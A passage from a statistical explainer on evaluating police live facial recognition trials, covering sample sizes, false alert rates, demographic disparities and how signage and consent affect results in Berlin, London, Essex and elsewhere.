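The checking of results also had weaknesses. Evaluators generally verified results on at least seven days a month and left the rest unchecked. For most of the days they checked in November 2017, a fault had destroyed the counts of passers-by, so they could calculate a hit rate but not a false alert rate. The MPs also asked how many correctly recognised volunteers had been carrying their transponders. Nobody had worked this out during the trial, and by then the police had deleted the personal data, as the law required. An evaluation team must finish any analysis that depends on identities before the deletion date, so it needs to list those analyses in the protocol.

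Officers did not check alerts on the monitors as part of the test, although the government maintained that they could recognise false alerts. The evaluators did not measure the effect of hats and scarves. The government saw no reason to expect different rates in real use, which seems optimistic. FIfF, a German association of computer professionals, had observed in 2017 that earlier tests failed largely because people did not look towards the camera. A wanted person has more reason than a volunteer to look away.

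Horst Seehofer, the interior minister, said the system had proved itself so well that its "broad implementation is now possible", as quoted in DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* (2019). The trial showed that commercial software could pick many willing commuters out of a station crowd, but it did not test whether officers could have handled the alerts.

### Barcodes in Oxford Street

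Four years later, the National Physical Laboratory used a simpler and stricter method for the Metropolitan Police. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023), the laboratory tested the software as a black box, measuring its output without examining its code. It recruited 401 people from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and they joined the crowds at five real deployments in July and August 2022.

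Each recruit wore a badge with a barcode, which staff scanned for each of ten walks through the zone of recognition. A round trip had to take at least a minute, presumably to keep the passes distinct. The scans logged 3,988 passes, close to the 4,010 expected with perfect attendance. Because the log was separate from the video, the laboratory could count a miss even when the software had not detected a face. The laboratory counted a walk caught by two cameras as one pass.

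The laboratory saved the video and later ran it through Corsight Apollo 4, the software used in Essex, against two watchlists. One contained the recruits' photographs and about 180,000 police custody images, so each pass by a recruit should have produced a correct match. The other contained only the custody images, so any match with a recruit was an error. The laboratory used the same 3,988 passes to calculate both the TPIR and the FPIR. The roughly 132,000 other passers-by made the scene realistic, but the laboratory discarded alerts for them because it did not know who they were.

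The laboratory's TPIR of 89.3% at threshold 55 is an average of the recruits' individual rates, so that someone with a few extra passes did not count for more. The results for the five days were:

| Date in 2022 | Street | Recruits | Passes | TPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Oxford Street, London | 71 | 706 | 84% |
| 14 July | Oxford Street, London | 60 | 600 | 91% |
| 16 July | Oxford Street, London | 89 | 890 | 85% |
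| 28 July | Piccadilly Circus, London | 136 | 1,350 | 93% |
| 13 August | Queen Street, Cardiff | 45 | 442 | 91% |

Results at Oxford Street ranged from 84% to 91% within ten days, all of them sunny. The recruits also changed from day to day, so the weather and equipment may not explain the difference. Still, a police force that had tested on only one of these days could have got a result several points too high or too low.

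The recruits were in some ways easy to recognize. Staff photographed them on the day of their walk, in even indoor light, facing the camera and without glasses. Staff also told them to walk normally and asked them not to look down at a phone as they approached the camera, though they did not have to look at the camera. The laboratory acknowledged that some people in a real crowd avoid showing their faces, by accident or on purpose, and said it was interested in the faces the system did process. The 89% is therefore a good measure of the software's performance with recent photographs and reasonably visible faces. The software is likely to perform worse on suspects with old photographs and lowered heads.

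### How seven errors became "1 in 57,000"

The laboratory predicted one false alert in 57,000 passes for a list of 1,800 images by dividing its measured rate, seven false alerts in 3,988 passes (about one in 570), by 100. The predicted rate needs more interpretation because nobody observed 57,000 passes.

The reasoning is as follows. Let *p* be the chance that a passer-by's face scores above the threshold against one picture of somebody else. If the comparisons are independent, a watchlist of *N* pictures gives

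$$\text{FPIR}(N) = 1-(1-p)^N \approx Np$$

The approximation is very good as long as *Np* is small. With 180,000 pictures and a rate of one in 570, *p* is about one in 100 million. Multiplying that by 1,800 gives one in 57,000.

The assumption of independence is the doubtful one. Suppose a passer-by resembles exactly one of the 180,000 pictures. A random selection of 1,800 has a 1% chance of including that picture, so dividing by 100 is correct. If she resembles five of the pictures, the chance that the selection includes at least one is nearly 5%, and dividing by 100 makes the system look nearly five times better than it is. This could easily happen, because the 180,000 images showed only about 116,000 people, and some lookalikes will have been on the list more than once. The laboratory logged only the best match for each appearance, so its results don't show how often passers-by resembled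 several pictures. The laboratory could test the assumption by drawing many random lists of 1,800 and replaying the video against each.

The calculation also treats a real watchlist as a random sample of the laboratory's list, which had equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers from three ethnic groups. A real list and the crowd in front of the camera might both consist mostly of young men from one town, which would make accidental resemblances more common. Only three recruits caused all seven false alerts, so a different set of recruits could have produced a noticeably different rate.

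Figures from live deployments offer a rough check on the laboratory's predictions. Essex Police says it recorded four false alerts among more than 108,000 faces, or one in 27,000. Its watchlists mostly have a little over 2,000 entries, for which the laboratory's method predicts two or three false alerts. Four is compatible with that, because counts this small vary a lot by chance. The force blamed all four on poor watchlist pictures, and its supplier has since set the system to reject such pictures. But the 16 deployments listed on the same web page add up to more than 281,000 faces, so the 108,000 figure is either old or incomplete.

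People who quote these rates can easily lose track of the watchlist size. Essex Police tells the public that the likelihood of a false alert is "less than 0.2%" and equates this with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The force seems to have combined the rate for a watchlist of 180,000 images with the prediction for one of 1,800.

The advice on the threshold may have a similar problem. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, considered lowering the threshold from 55 to 51. He thought a gain of 1.7% in identifications was not necessarily worth 0.23% more false alerts. An increase of that size is consistent with the 180,000-image list. At an average Essex deployment of about 17,600 faces, it would produce 40 extra false alerts. Scaled to the force's actual watchlists, the lower threshold would produce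 about one extra false alert every two deployments and one extra correct alert every six. His advice may still be right, but the choice is much closer than the two percentages suggest.

### Why did the software find only half of the actors in Essex?

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested the Essex system during a real deployment in Chelmsford by having 188 actors walk past the cameras on a police van, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. False alerts were extremely rare. But Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* reports a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of only 50.7% at threshold 55, compared with 89.3% in the laboratory at the same setting.

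The difference matters a great deal to the police. The 16 Essex deployments produced 118 apparently confirmed matches. If the software recognises 89% of the wanted people who pass, it missed about 14 others. If it recognises 51%, it missed about 115. Both estimates assume that the software recognises suspects as often as it recognises actors, which is probably generous.

Chance can't explain a gap of 39 percentage points. Even if all of an actor's passes had the same outcome, so that the Cambridge test amounted to 188 independent observations, chance would rarely shift the result by more than about seven points. The threshold was the same, so it can't explain the gap. Watchlist length can't either, because the laboratory's list was enormous, and extra faces can only make it harder for the right one to rank first.

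Other explanations are plausible, but so far they are conjecture:

- **Photographs.** The laboratory used studio-quality pictures from the same day. Older or poorer pictures of the Essex actors would have lowered their rate. If Bland and Verrey also took fresh portraits, this explanation fails.
- **Walking.** The laboratory's recruits had instructions to go through the zone of recognition and to keep their eyes off their phones. Actors who walked less obligingly, or at the edge of the zone, would have been harder to recognise.
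- **Light and cameras.** The laboratory's five days were all bright, and its rates still varied by nine points. A dull day or badly placed cameras might do more damage. Bland himself limited his conclusions to cameras "set up as they have been in Essex".
- **Counting.** A live system may hold back a repeat alert for somebody it has just recognised. An actor walking in circles would then appear to have been missed. The two teams may also have differed over which walks counted as a fair chance to recognise someone.
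- **Live processing.** A computer in a van has to keep up with the crowd and may skip video frames when it is busy. The laboratory could replay its recordings without that pressure.
- **Software version.** The Cambridge research took place between January and June 2025, and the supplier later told Essex Police that it had improved the product. If the improvements came before the laboratory's test, it may have tested a better version.

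The most likely causes are the cameras, the light and the way people walked. NEC's competing software also recognised 89% of passes in the laboratory's 2022 footage, which suggests that the footage affected the result more than the choice of software did. This is only an indication, because two products can miss different passes and still reach the same total.

Essex Police's summary of the two studies says both found that environmental conditions had an effect, but it doesn't explain why their results differed. The county's data ethics committee had advised the force to bring the two research teams together and ask them about the difference, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

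Repeating the Chelmsford test could explain much of why the live system recognised only about 50% of the seeded participants. The force would record video as seeded participants walked past, and the evaluators would later replay it through the same software version with the same watchlist. If the replay recognised far more people than the live system had, that would suggest a problem with live processing or the handling of repeat alerts. If the rate stayed near 50%, the evaluators could replay the video with fresh portraits in the watchlist. Any remaining misses would probably be due to the cameras, the light or how people walked. Essex Police normally deletes deployment footage within 31 days, so it would need to arrange before the test to keep the recording.

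## How large must a trial be?

Even with perfect ground truth, a short trial may not reveal a rare error. If software wrongly flags one passer-by in 1,000, a police force that scans 500 faces will probably see no false alerts. The trial team therefore has to work out in advance how many passes in front of the camera it needs and who should make them.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose that every pass by someone who is not on the watchlist has the same chance *p* of setting off a false alert, and that the passes are independent. The chance of no false alerts in *n* passes is then $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

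$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$ when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After *n* passes without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no errors would have been less than 5%.

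A police force that wants to show a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000, the College of Policing's suggested limit, therefore needs about 3,000 passes without a false alert. It needs about 4,700 passes if one false alert occurs and 6,300 if two do. It's wise to plan for more than the minimum, because software that meets the limit can still fail the trial by chance. Software with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 passes without a false alert.

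These numbers apply to each group that the force wants to make a claim about. If a group makes up a tenth of the crowd, 30,000 people have to walk past the camera for 3,000 of them to belong to that group. Black people make up about 4% of the population of England and Wales, so the force would need more than 70,000 passes in a crowd with that mix. Someone also has to estimate how many members of each group passed the camera, because a false alert rate can't be calculated from the number of false alerts alone.

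The rule of three also requires verifying that the count really is zero. After Essex Police resumed its deployments, it scanned 353,000 faces and reported no false matches, according to Biometric Update. The rule would put the upper limit on the false match rate at 1 in 118,000. But only 143 of the 173 alerts led to an intervention. If the other 30 were all false, the rate would be about 1 in 12,000.

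An upper limit is enough for a force that only needs to know whether errors are rare. Measuring the rate itself takes more data, and biometric testers use a rule of 30 for this. Under the rule, they need at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. This is because a count of rare, independent events typically varies by about its own square root. For 30 errors that is about 5.5, and a 90% interval extends 1.645 times as far in each direction, which is nine errors, or 30% of the total.

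Collecting 30 errors takes 30,000 passes at an error rate of 1 in 1,000. At the rate of 1 in 57,000 that the National Physical Laboratory predicted for a short watchlist, it would take 1.7 million passes, or nearly 100 deployments of the usual Essex size. The laboratory therefore used a very large watchlist, which produces far more false alerts from the same crowd.

### Large crowds with few suspects

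The Home Office tested live facial recognition at the Welsh ferry port of Holyhead in November 2025. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* reports that eight deployments scanned about 7,500 faces, with watchlists of up to 4,868 people and a threshold of 0.64. There were two interventions, one arrest and no false alerts. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the false alert rate of 1 in 2,500, or 0.04%, so the system met its target of 0.1%.

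Zero false alerts was the likely result from the start. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) had already reported National Physical Laboratory tests of the same NEC software with 178,000 watchlist images. At a slightly more lenient threshold of 0.62, there were two false alerts in 4,000 passes. Scaling that rate down to the longest Holyhead watchlist gives about one false alert in 73,000 passes, so 7,500 passengers had roughly a 90% chance of producing none.

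The Holyhead trial provides almost no evidence about whether the technology is beneficial. It produced one arrest, so the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere between one per 1,300 faces and one per 300,000. The head of Border Force nevertheless told The Sun that the results showed the technology could considerably reduce long waits at the border, although none of the published counts measured queues.

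British Transport Police scanned a far larger crowd in its 2026 pilot at London railway stations. By June it had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. By late September the total had passed 500,000, with still only one false match and no arrests, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026).

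The pilot is good evidence that false alerts are rare. With one false alert in 500,000 passes, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1 in 105,000. But we can't learn from it whether the system can recognise a wanted person, because nobody knows whether any walked past. If the system recognises half of the wanted people who pass, it would miss five out of five only 3% of the time. So either very few wanted people walked past or the system recognised far fewer than half of them. Adding a few dozen volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past could have settled the question in an afternoon.

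If stations resemble high streets, bad luck cannot plausibly explain the lack of correct alerts. The first four deployments in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) covered about 61,000 faces and produced 33 alerts, of which the force confirmed 32 as correct. At that rate, 500,000 faces would have yielded about 260 correct alerts. But the force sent its cameras to crime hotspots with a watchlist of more than 16,800 entries. Fraser Sampson, an expert on biometrics and surveillance cameras, was similarly cautious about the railway results, saying that the place, time of day and watchlist all have to be right.

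The pilot's lack of correct alerts is evidence about value for money, although Big Brother Watch's description of the pilot as a failure is too strong as a judgement of the software. The 18 deployments cost £320,786, according to Российская газета's *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of Guardian reporting. By the rule of three, 18 deployments like these would produce at most about three correct alerts on average, so the cost per correct alert is probably more than £100,000. This estimate applies only to the same kind of station, watchlist and staffing. The force moved some deployments to Underground stations in August, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026), and should count those separately.

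New York had a similar problem when it tested Evolv's AI weapons scanners in its subway in 2024. Police carried out 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days and had 118 false positives, or 4.29% of scans, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. Insurance Journal's *AI Weapons Scanners in NYC Subway Found Zero Guns in Month Test* (2024) reports that the scanners also found 12 knives, but the police wouldn't say whether these were illegal blades or permitted tools such as pocket knives. Even if all 12 were illegal, about 9% of the alarms were useful.

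The trial was large enough to measure false alarms. By the reasoning behind the rule of 30, 118 errors imply a true rate of between about 3.6% and 4.9%. But the trial was far too small to test gun detection on ordinary passengers. If one rider in 5,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would have had a 58% chance of finding none. The police also did not say how many riders refused a search. Someone with a gun has an obvious reason to refuse, and scanning more of the people who agree would still miss those who refuse.

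A small number of staged tests could have answered the question about guns. If testers carried an unloaded gun through the scanner 60 times and the scanner sounded the alarm every time, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 5%. They would need to vary the gun, the bag and the person, because 60 walks by one officer with the same pistol in the same pocket would provide little more evidence than one walk.

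### Why ten walks are not ten people

Facial recognition tests have the same problem when one person walks past the camera repeatedly. Someone whose face is hard to recognise on the first walk will probably be hard to recognise on the second, so ten walks by one person provide less information than one walk each by ten people.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the result of one walk is no guide to the same person's next result, and 1 if all of a person's walks end the same way. Let each result have variance σ². If a person walks past *m* times, the sum of the results contains *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. The variance of the person's average is therefore

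$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

For independent walks it would be σ²/*m*. The factor in brackets, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of passes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent passes that would be equally informative.

The National Physical Laboratory published enough data in 2026 for readers to calculate the design effect for its test. Its TPIR of 89.3% has a standard error, the typical size of the chance error, of 0.9 percentage points. If all 3,988 passes had been independent, the standard error would have been 0.49 points. The design effect is the square of the ratio of these two errors, about 3.4, so the passes were worth about 1,200 independent ones. With ten walks per person, this implies a ρ of about 0.27.

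A team that can log 4,000 passes should therefore spread them over as many people as it can afford. With the laboratory's TPIR and a ρ of 0.27, the options compare as follows:

| Participants | Walks each | Effective sample size | Standard error of the TPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | about 350 | 1.7 points |
| 400 | 10 | about 1,170 | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 4 | about 2,210 | 0.7 points |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.5 points |

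Recruiting people costs more than asking them to walk past again, so ten walks each was a sensible compromise for measuring the TPIR. It works less well for false alerts. There were only seven, from three people, and the laboratory's group rates imply that five came from one Black woman, whom the software wrongly matched on about half of her walks. Without her, the measured FPIR would have been about 70% lower.

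The rule of 30 assumes independent errors, so it is safer to count the people affected. At threshold 45 the laboratory recorded 48 false alerts, which is more than 30, but they came from only 27 people. One participant in Mansfield's study had photographs that scored above 0.6 against five different people in the police images. Mansfield couldn't find a reason, and noted that some people are more prone to false matches.

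Live figures have this weakness too. Many of the 500,000 faces at London's stations must have belonged to commuters who passed on several days, so the true upper limit on false alerts is somewhat higher than 1 in 105,000.

Passes also cluster by day, since everyone who walks past on one afternoon shares the same light, cameras and crowd. For predicting the TPIR on a future day, the laboratory's sample is closer to five days than to 401 people, and the uncertainty grows from about ±2 percentage points to about ±5. Even that range is too narrow, because all five days were sunny and in the same summer.

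### Did the software recognise some groups better?

Comparisons between groups need larger samples still, because each group contains only some of the participants and both rates are uncertain. The laboratory's 2026 test had between 45 and 86 people in each combination of gender and its three main ethnic groups. At threshold 55 it found:

| Group | TPIR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 94.3% | 1.4 points |
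| Asian men | 92.4% | 2.4 points |
| Asian women | 89.2% | 2.3 points |
| White women | 88.8% | 2.2 points |
| Black women | 87.8% | 2.6 points |
| White men | 86.5% | 2.1 points |

The laboratory tested all six groups together and got a *p*-value of 0.15. This means that if the software recognised every group equally well, chance would produce differences at least this large 15% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the *p*-value is below 0.05, so the laboratory reported no significant difference.

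Comparing only the top and bottom groups gives a very different impression. The gap is 7.8 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{1.4^2+2.1^2} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

The gap is thus about 3.1 times its standard error, which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.002. The overall test is less sensitive to this gap because it also includes four groups with intermediate rates. The usual form of the test also assumes that individuals' rates vary by the same amount in every group, but they varied only about half as much among Black men as among White men.

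However, six groups form 15 pairs, and picking the most extreme pair after seeing the results will often give a small *p*-value by luck. Multiplying the *p*-value by 15, a simple correction, gives about 0.04. This is just below the usual limit, but the published figures are rounded and the laboratory also compared age groups. The laboratory did not correct for multiple tests, and acknowledged that such corrections make it easier to miss a real difference.

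Corrections of this kind don't account for the uneven spread of groups across the five days. 28 July had the most Black recruits and the highest TPIR, which the laboratory says contributed to the differences between groups. But the rate that day could also have been high partly because more Black recruits came. The laboratory could separate these explanations by comparing Black and White recruits who walked on the same day, or could have avoided the problem by inviting the same mix of people each day.

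Mansfield's 2023 study shows how an uneven spread can mislead. It tested NEC's software on the same footage, and the software recognised participants under 21 significantly less often than older ones. But most of the under-21s were police cadets who all came on 16 July, the most crowded day. That day, the software recognised people shorter than 170 cm on 77% of passes and taller people on 91%. Mansfield concluded that age, height and crowding all contributed, since taller people probably hid shorter ones from the camera.

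The Cambridge test in Chelmsford did find a significant difference. The Essex system was more likely to recognise Black participants than those from other ethnic groups, and more likely to recognise men than women, according to Liberty Investigates. The results of the two studies point in the same direction, with Black men recognised most often in both, though Essex Police presents the studies as disagreeing about whether the disparity was significant. One study can reach significance at the 0.05 level and the other fall short even if both measured the same effect. Together they are better evidence of a real difference than either is alone.

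The Cambridge results on false alerts are weaker. *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the researchers as saying four of the six false identifications involved Black people, who accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations (23.8%). They thought this was unlikely to be due to chance, but called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive". If the errors were independent and unrelated to race, at least four of the six would involve Black people only about 3% of the time.

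That calculation depends on how many people caused the six errors. Liberty Investigates refers to six people, but the quoted passage gives the number of identifications, and one participant could have caused several. If one person had caused all four errors, as one woman caused five of the seven in the laboratory, the chance that this person happened to be Black would be nearly one in four. The researchers can settle this by publishing the number of people affected.

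### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

Essex Police took the laboratory's results to mean that threshold 55 delivers "an equitable policing response, with no evidence of demographic disparity in outcomes". The laboratory had encouraged this reading by counting any difference that isn't statistically significant as equitable. This reverses the burden of proof, because a test with fewer people is less likely to detect a difference, and almost any system would pass a test with too few people.

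In Mansfield's study, NEC's software recognised Black women on 83% of passes and everyone else on 90%, with a *p*-value of 0.051. Mansfield therefore classed the system as equitable between ethnic and gender groups. But the data are compatible with any gap from zero to about 14 percentage points. If the study had found the same rates with a quarter as many people, the *p*-value would have been about 0.3, and the system would have passed by a much wider margin on weaker evidence.

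Evaluators need an equivalence test to support a claim of equality. Before the trial, they choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant. Afterwards, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the actual difference and may call the groups equivalent only if the whole interval lies within that margin. A small sample widens the interval, which makes it harder to show that the system meets this standard.

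With a margin of five percentage points, chosen here only as an illustration, the laboratory's 2026 figures give these results:

| Comparison | Difference in TPIR | 90% confidence interval | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian minus Black | −0.1 points | −3.8 to 3.6 | Yes |
| Men minus women | 1.9 points | −1.1 to 4.9 | Yes, barely |
| Black minus White | 3.2 points | −0.3 to 6.7 | Not shown |
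| Black men minus White men | 7.8 points | 3.6 to 12.0 | Not shown |

The laboratory's overall tests found no significant differences by gender, ethnicity or the two combined, but only the top two comparisons in the table support a claim of equality. Choosing the margin is partly an ethical decision about how much inequality is tolerable, so statisticians shouldn't make it alone.

The margin largely determines the size of the trial. In the laboratory's test, individual recognition rates had a standard deviation σ of about 18 points. If two groups really have equal rates, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin Δ is roughly

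$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(1.645+1.282)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The 1.645 comes from the 90% interval and the 1.282 from the 80% chance of success. For a margin of five points, this gives about 220 people per group, each walking past ten times. With six groups, that is more than 1,300 people, over three times as many as the laboratory recruited. A margin of two points would require nearly 1,400 people per group.

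False alerts are even harder to compare across groups, because a stricter threshold leaves fewer errors to compare. In the 2026 test, the differences in FPIR were significant at threshold 50 and below. At threshold 40, with the full 180,000-image watchlist, the software wrongly flagged Black participants on 7.0% of passes and White participants on 0.3%. At threshold 55 the difference was no longer significant, but only three people had false alerts, none of them White. The disparity may have shrunk, or there may have been too few errors to detect it.

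Essex Police cannot fill the gap with its live results. It says an assessment of past deployments showed no disparity following an alert, intervention or arrest. But those records don't include people the system missed, and the force doesn't normally collect demographic data about its watchlists, so it cannot tell whether the system finds some groups more readily than others.

A similar argument has continued over the 2023 NEC study. The Metropolitan Police has relied on it as evidence that its software is not biased at the settings it uses, while Pete Fussey, who co-wrote the Essex University report on the London trials, has objected that the sample was too small to support that. Mansfield had found a clear imbalance at a threshold of 0.56, where 22 of the 33 people with false alerts were Black although Black recruits made up only 29% of passes. At 0.60 he reported no significant imbalance,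 but with the settings behind his headline results, all seven people affected were Asian or Black. White recruits made up more than 40% of the participants, so if ethnicity had made no difference, the chance that none of the seven would be White was about 2%. (This comparison is also one chosen after seeing the results.)

At 0.64, the threshold the force used in January 2026, there were no false alerts for any group. Black recruits made about 1,160 of the 4,000 passes, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.26% for them with the 178,000-image watchlist, or about 1 in 4,000 when scaled to a list of 16,800. The real limit is higher, because the passes came from only 111 people. The force has a good case that false alerts at 0.64 are rare, but Fussey is right that this result can't establish equal rates. Even a tenfold difference, such as 1 in 50,000 for Black passers-by and 1 in 500,000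 for White passers-by, would probably have produced no false alerts in this test.

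## How do signs and consent affect the results?

Sample size calculations assume that the trial doesn't change who passes the cameras. A police force can make this assumption false by telling the public about the trial. People should know about it and be able to refuse, but once they know, some will take another street, cover their faces with a scarf or postpone a theft. Researchers call such changes *reactivity*. Collecting more data doesn't remove the error, because the people with the strongest reason to react are often the ones the police are looking for.

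### How notice changes the numbers

Wanted people may avoid a street where signs announce the trial. In the imaginary street, where 10 of the 10,000 passers-by are on the watchlist, a sign that scares off nine of those ten lowers the precision from 44% to 7%, although the software works as well as before. Researchers also can't tell from the number of correct alerts whether wanted people stayed away or the software missed them. The software issues four correct alerts if half of the wanted people stay away and it recognises 80% of the rest, but also if nobody stays away and it recognises only 40%.

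Other people may avoid the cameras or cover their faces, for privacy or because they expect trouble from the police. If the groups most prone to false alerts do this most, the software can look safer than it is. In the laboratory, at a threshold of 40, which is lower than the police use, the false alert rate was 7.0% for Black participants and 0.3% for White ones. At those rates, a crowd that is one-fifth Black and four-fifths White would have an overall rate of about 1.6%. If half of the Black passers-by took another route, the overall rate would fall to about 1.0%.

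Recruited volunteers are more cooperative than the crowd. They avoid neither the camera nor the trial, they know that the software is supposed to recognise them, and they usually have no reason to hide.

Finally, the trial team may credit the software with deterrence that the sign or the police van caused. A facial recognition deployment also puts uniformed officers on the street, and Fussey and Murray point out that visible officers are an established and inexpensive way to deter crime. Thefts could therefore fall while the van is there even if the cameras contribute nothing.

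### Signs, detours and arrests in London

The Metropolitan Police put up information boards and handed out leaflets at its trials. At most of the deployments Fussey and Murray observed, someone reading a board was outside the cameras' view but would enter it within a few seconds of walking on. On the first morning in Soho, people passed the cameras before they reached the signs, and the van was unmarked. The force partly corrected this in the afternoon, when it moved to Leicester Square and leaned a sign against the van.

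The leaflets also varied between deployments, which is another reason not to compare the deployments' results directly. The Stratford leaflets gave less detail about the purpose of the cameras and the people sought than those for the previous year's Notting Hill Carnival. The force restored some of the detail for Soho, then reused the shorter Stratford leaflets in Romford.

The second Stratford deployment produced a single alert in ten hours, and some officers blamed publicity. One complained that "by the afternoon everyone in the neighbourhood knew about the trial". This is plausible, but wanted people may have been absent from the camera sites in both Stratford and Soho for reasons unrelated to the signs. The police had chosen Stratford because of crime figures for the surrounding area, but the worst spots were some distance from the shopping centre where the cameras stood. In Soho, the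 violence that concerned the police peaked between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m. at weekends, while the cameras ran during the day on a Monday and a Tuesday.

Avoiding the cameras could lead to a police stop. At Stratford, officers were told in their briefing that turning around was not in itself suspicious, but that it showed the technology was disrupting crime. In Soho, they were told to consider stopping people who avoided the cameras "intentionally". The police reported no such stops there, although Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, said she had seen officers check a young man who had covered his face against the cold. In Romford, the briefing left more to officers' discretion.

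Officers arrested eight people at the first Romford deployment, in January 2019. Only two of the arrests followed alerts from the cameras on the van. Two others were of suspected shoplifters in a nearby shopping centre, and the remaining four were of people who had avoided the cameras. One of them had hidden their face with a hood, and a handheld device then matched them to a watchlist entry for a serious offence. Officers arrested the other three for drug offences, after two of them had run down a side street on passing the information boards. These arrests occupied the officers and ended the deployment early, so people's reactions to the trial also shortened it.

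Attributing all eight arrests to facial recognition would credit the software with the effects of a sign and an officer's suspicion. The four arrests also don't show that avoidance reliably indicates guilt, because we don't know how many innocent people turned away.

In the best-known case from that day, a man covered his face with a scarf and received a £90 fine for a public order offence. Campaigners who were there said that officers had goaded him until he swore, while the police said he had become aggressive and abusive. One of the researchers watched unreleased media footage that shows the confrontation escalating and an officer photographing him with a handheld device, with no indication that he agreed. The device found no match.

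### Marked lanes in Berlin

At Berlin's Südkreuz station, markings on floors and doors separated areas with facial recognition from areas without it, and posters referred passengers to the federal police website. In an earlier answer to MPs, *Polizeiliche biometriegestützte Identifizierung von Personen über biometrische Gesichtsdaten* (2017), the German government said that passengers could easily avoid the test area. Critics considered the ways to avoid it inadequate. Avoidance damaged the results less than in London because the evaluators counted hits only among the tagged volunteers. If many other passengers had avoided the area, the volunteers would have been easier to see, but the evaluators could still have counted them.

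The volunteers spoke with a recruiter and signed a consent form. They later learned that their transponders also recorded speed and temperature, and critics questioned whether they had known enough to consent. Each received a 25-euro gift card, and Apple Watches went to the few who passed the cameras most often. A small payment doesn't make consent involuntary, but a prize for the most passes can distort an average. Suppose ten volunteers pass 400 times each and the software recognises them on 90% of passes, while 90 others pass 50 times each and it recognises them on 60%. The average over all passes is 74%, but the average over people is 63%. Evaluators should report the average over people if they want to know how well the software recognises a typical volunteer.

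### Advance notice in Essex

As well as putting up signs, Essex Police publishes the dates and places of deployments several days ahead, except in very exceptional circumstances. It says that avoiding a deployment is not in itself a reason for officers to approach someone. In June 2026, for example, its website listed four dates in Southend and one in Clacton. People on the watchlist could use these listings to stay away. Many evidently did not, since the 16 deployments listed on the site led to 118 apparently confirmed matches, but this number doesn't show how many others did.

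The force also adapts its signs to its aims. According to the procedure that Essex Police updated in April 2026, "unduly extensive signage may undermine the effectiveness of a deployment" that seeks offenders who have been wanted for a long time. To protect an event, officers may instead use several layers of signs and hand out leaflets to keep troublemakers away. This is sensible policing, but it makes deployments harder to compare. Deployments with few signs may produce more arrests than those with many, even if the software and the number of wanted people living nearby are the same. To account for this, the force would need to record how many signs it used, where they stood and when it announced each deployment.

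### Has anyone measured avoidance?

There are few direct measurements of how signs and consent affect results. The German government said in 2017 that it couldn't predict how people at Südkreuz would behave and that showing changes in behaviour was not part of the project. Fussey and Murray recorded police stops and arrests, but these leave out people who crossed the road to avoid the cameras and weren't stopped. There is only anecdotal evidence of how many people understood the signs. Carlo told the researchers that she could count on one hand the passers-by who seemed really informed about the London trials. Her group was there to campaign against the technology, so its members probably didn't speak to a representative sample.

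There is slightly more evidence on deterrence. Biometric Update reports that Bland and Verrey also examined whether deployments affected crime levels, as part of the Cambridge research in Essex. According to Big Brother Watch, they found no noticeable impact during or after deployments. If so, there was no clear benefit to attribute to the software, the signs or the officers. They could still have missed a small effect, because crime in any one town centre varies a lot from day to day.

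### When does passing a sign count as consent?

Fussey and Murray set three conditions for meaningful consent. People must have adequate information, a real alternative, and freedom to choose it without a penalty. They also need time to think, which a board a few seconds' walk from the camera hardly allows. The cases compare as follows:

| Place | Notice before the cameras | Way round | Police response to avoidance |
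|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford | A few seconds | An 18-minute detour, or paying to go through the Underground station | Mixed instructions |
| Soho, first morning | None | No chance to choose one | Officers to consider stopping "intentional" avoiders |
| Romford | A few seconds | Crossing the street | Left to officers' discretion, with four arrests on the first day |
| Berlin | Floor and door markings | A lane without facial recognition | None reported |
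| Essex | Usually several days, for people who check | Going elsewhere or at another time | Avoidance alone doesn't justify using police powers |

People in Romford could easily take a route around the cameras, but they risked being stopped if they did. Some who would have preferred to avoid the cameras may have walked past them so as not to look suspicious. That would make avoidance look rare, and it would mean that walking past the cameras was not evidence of consent.

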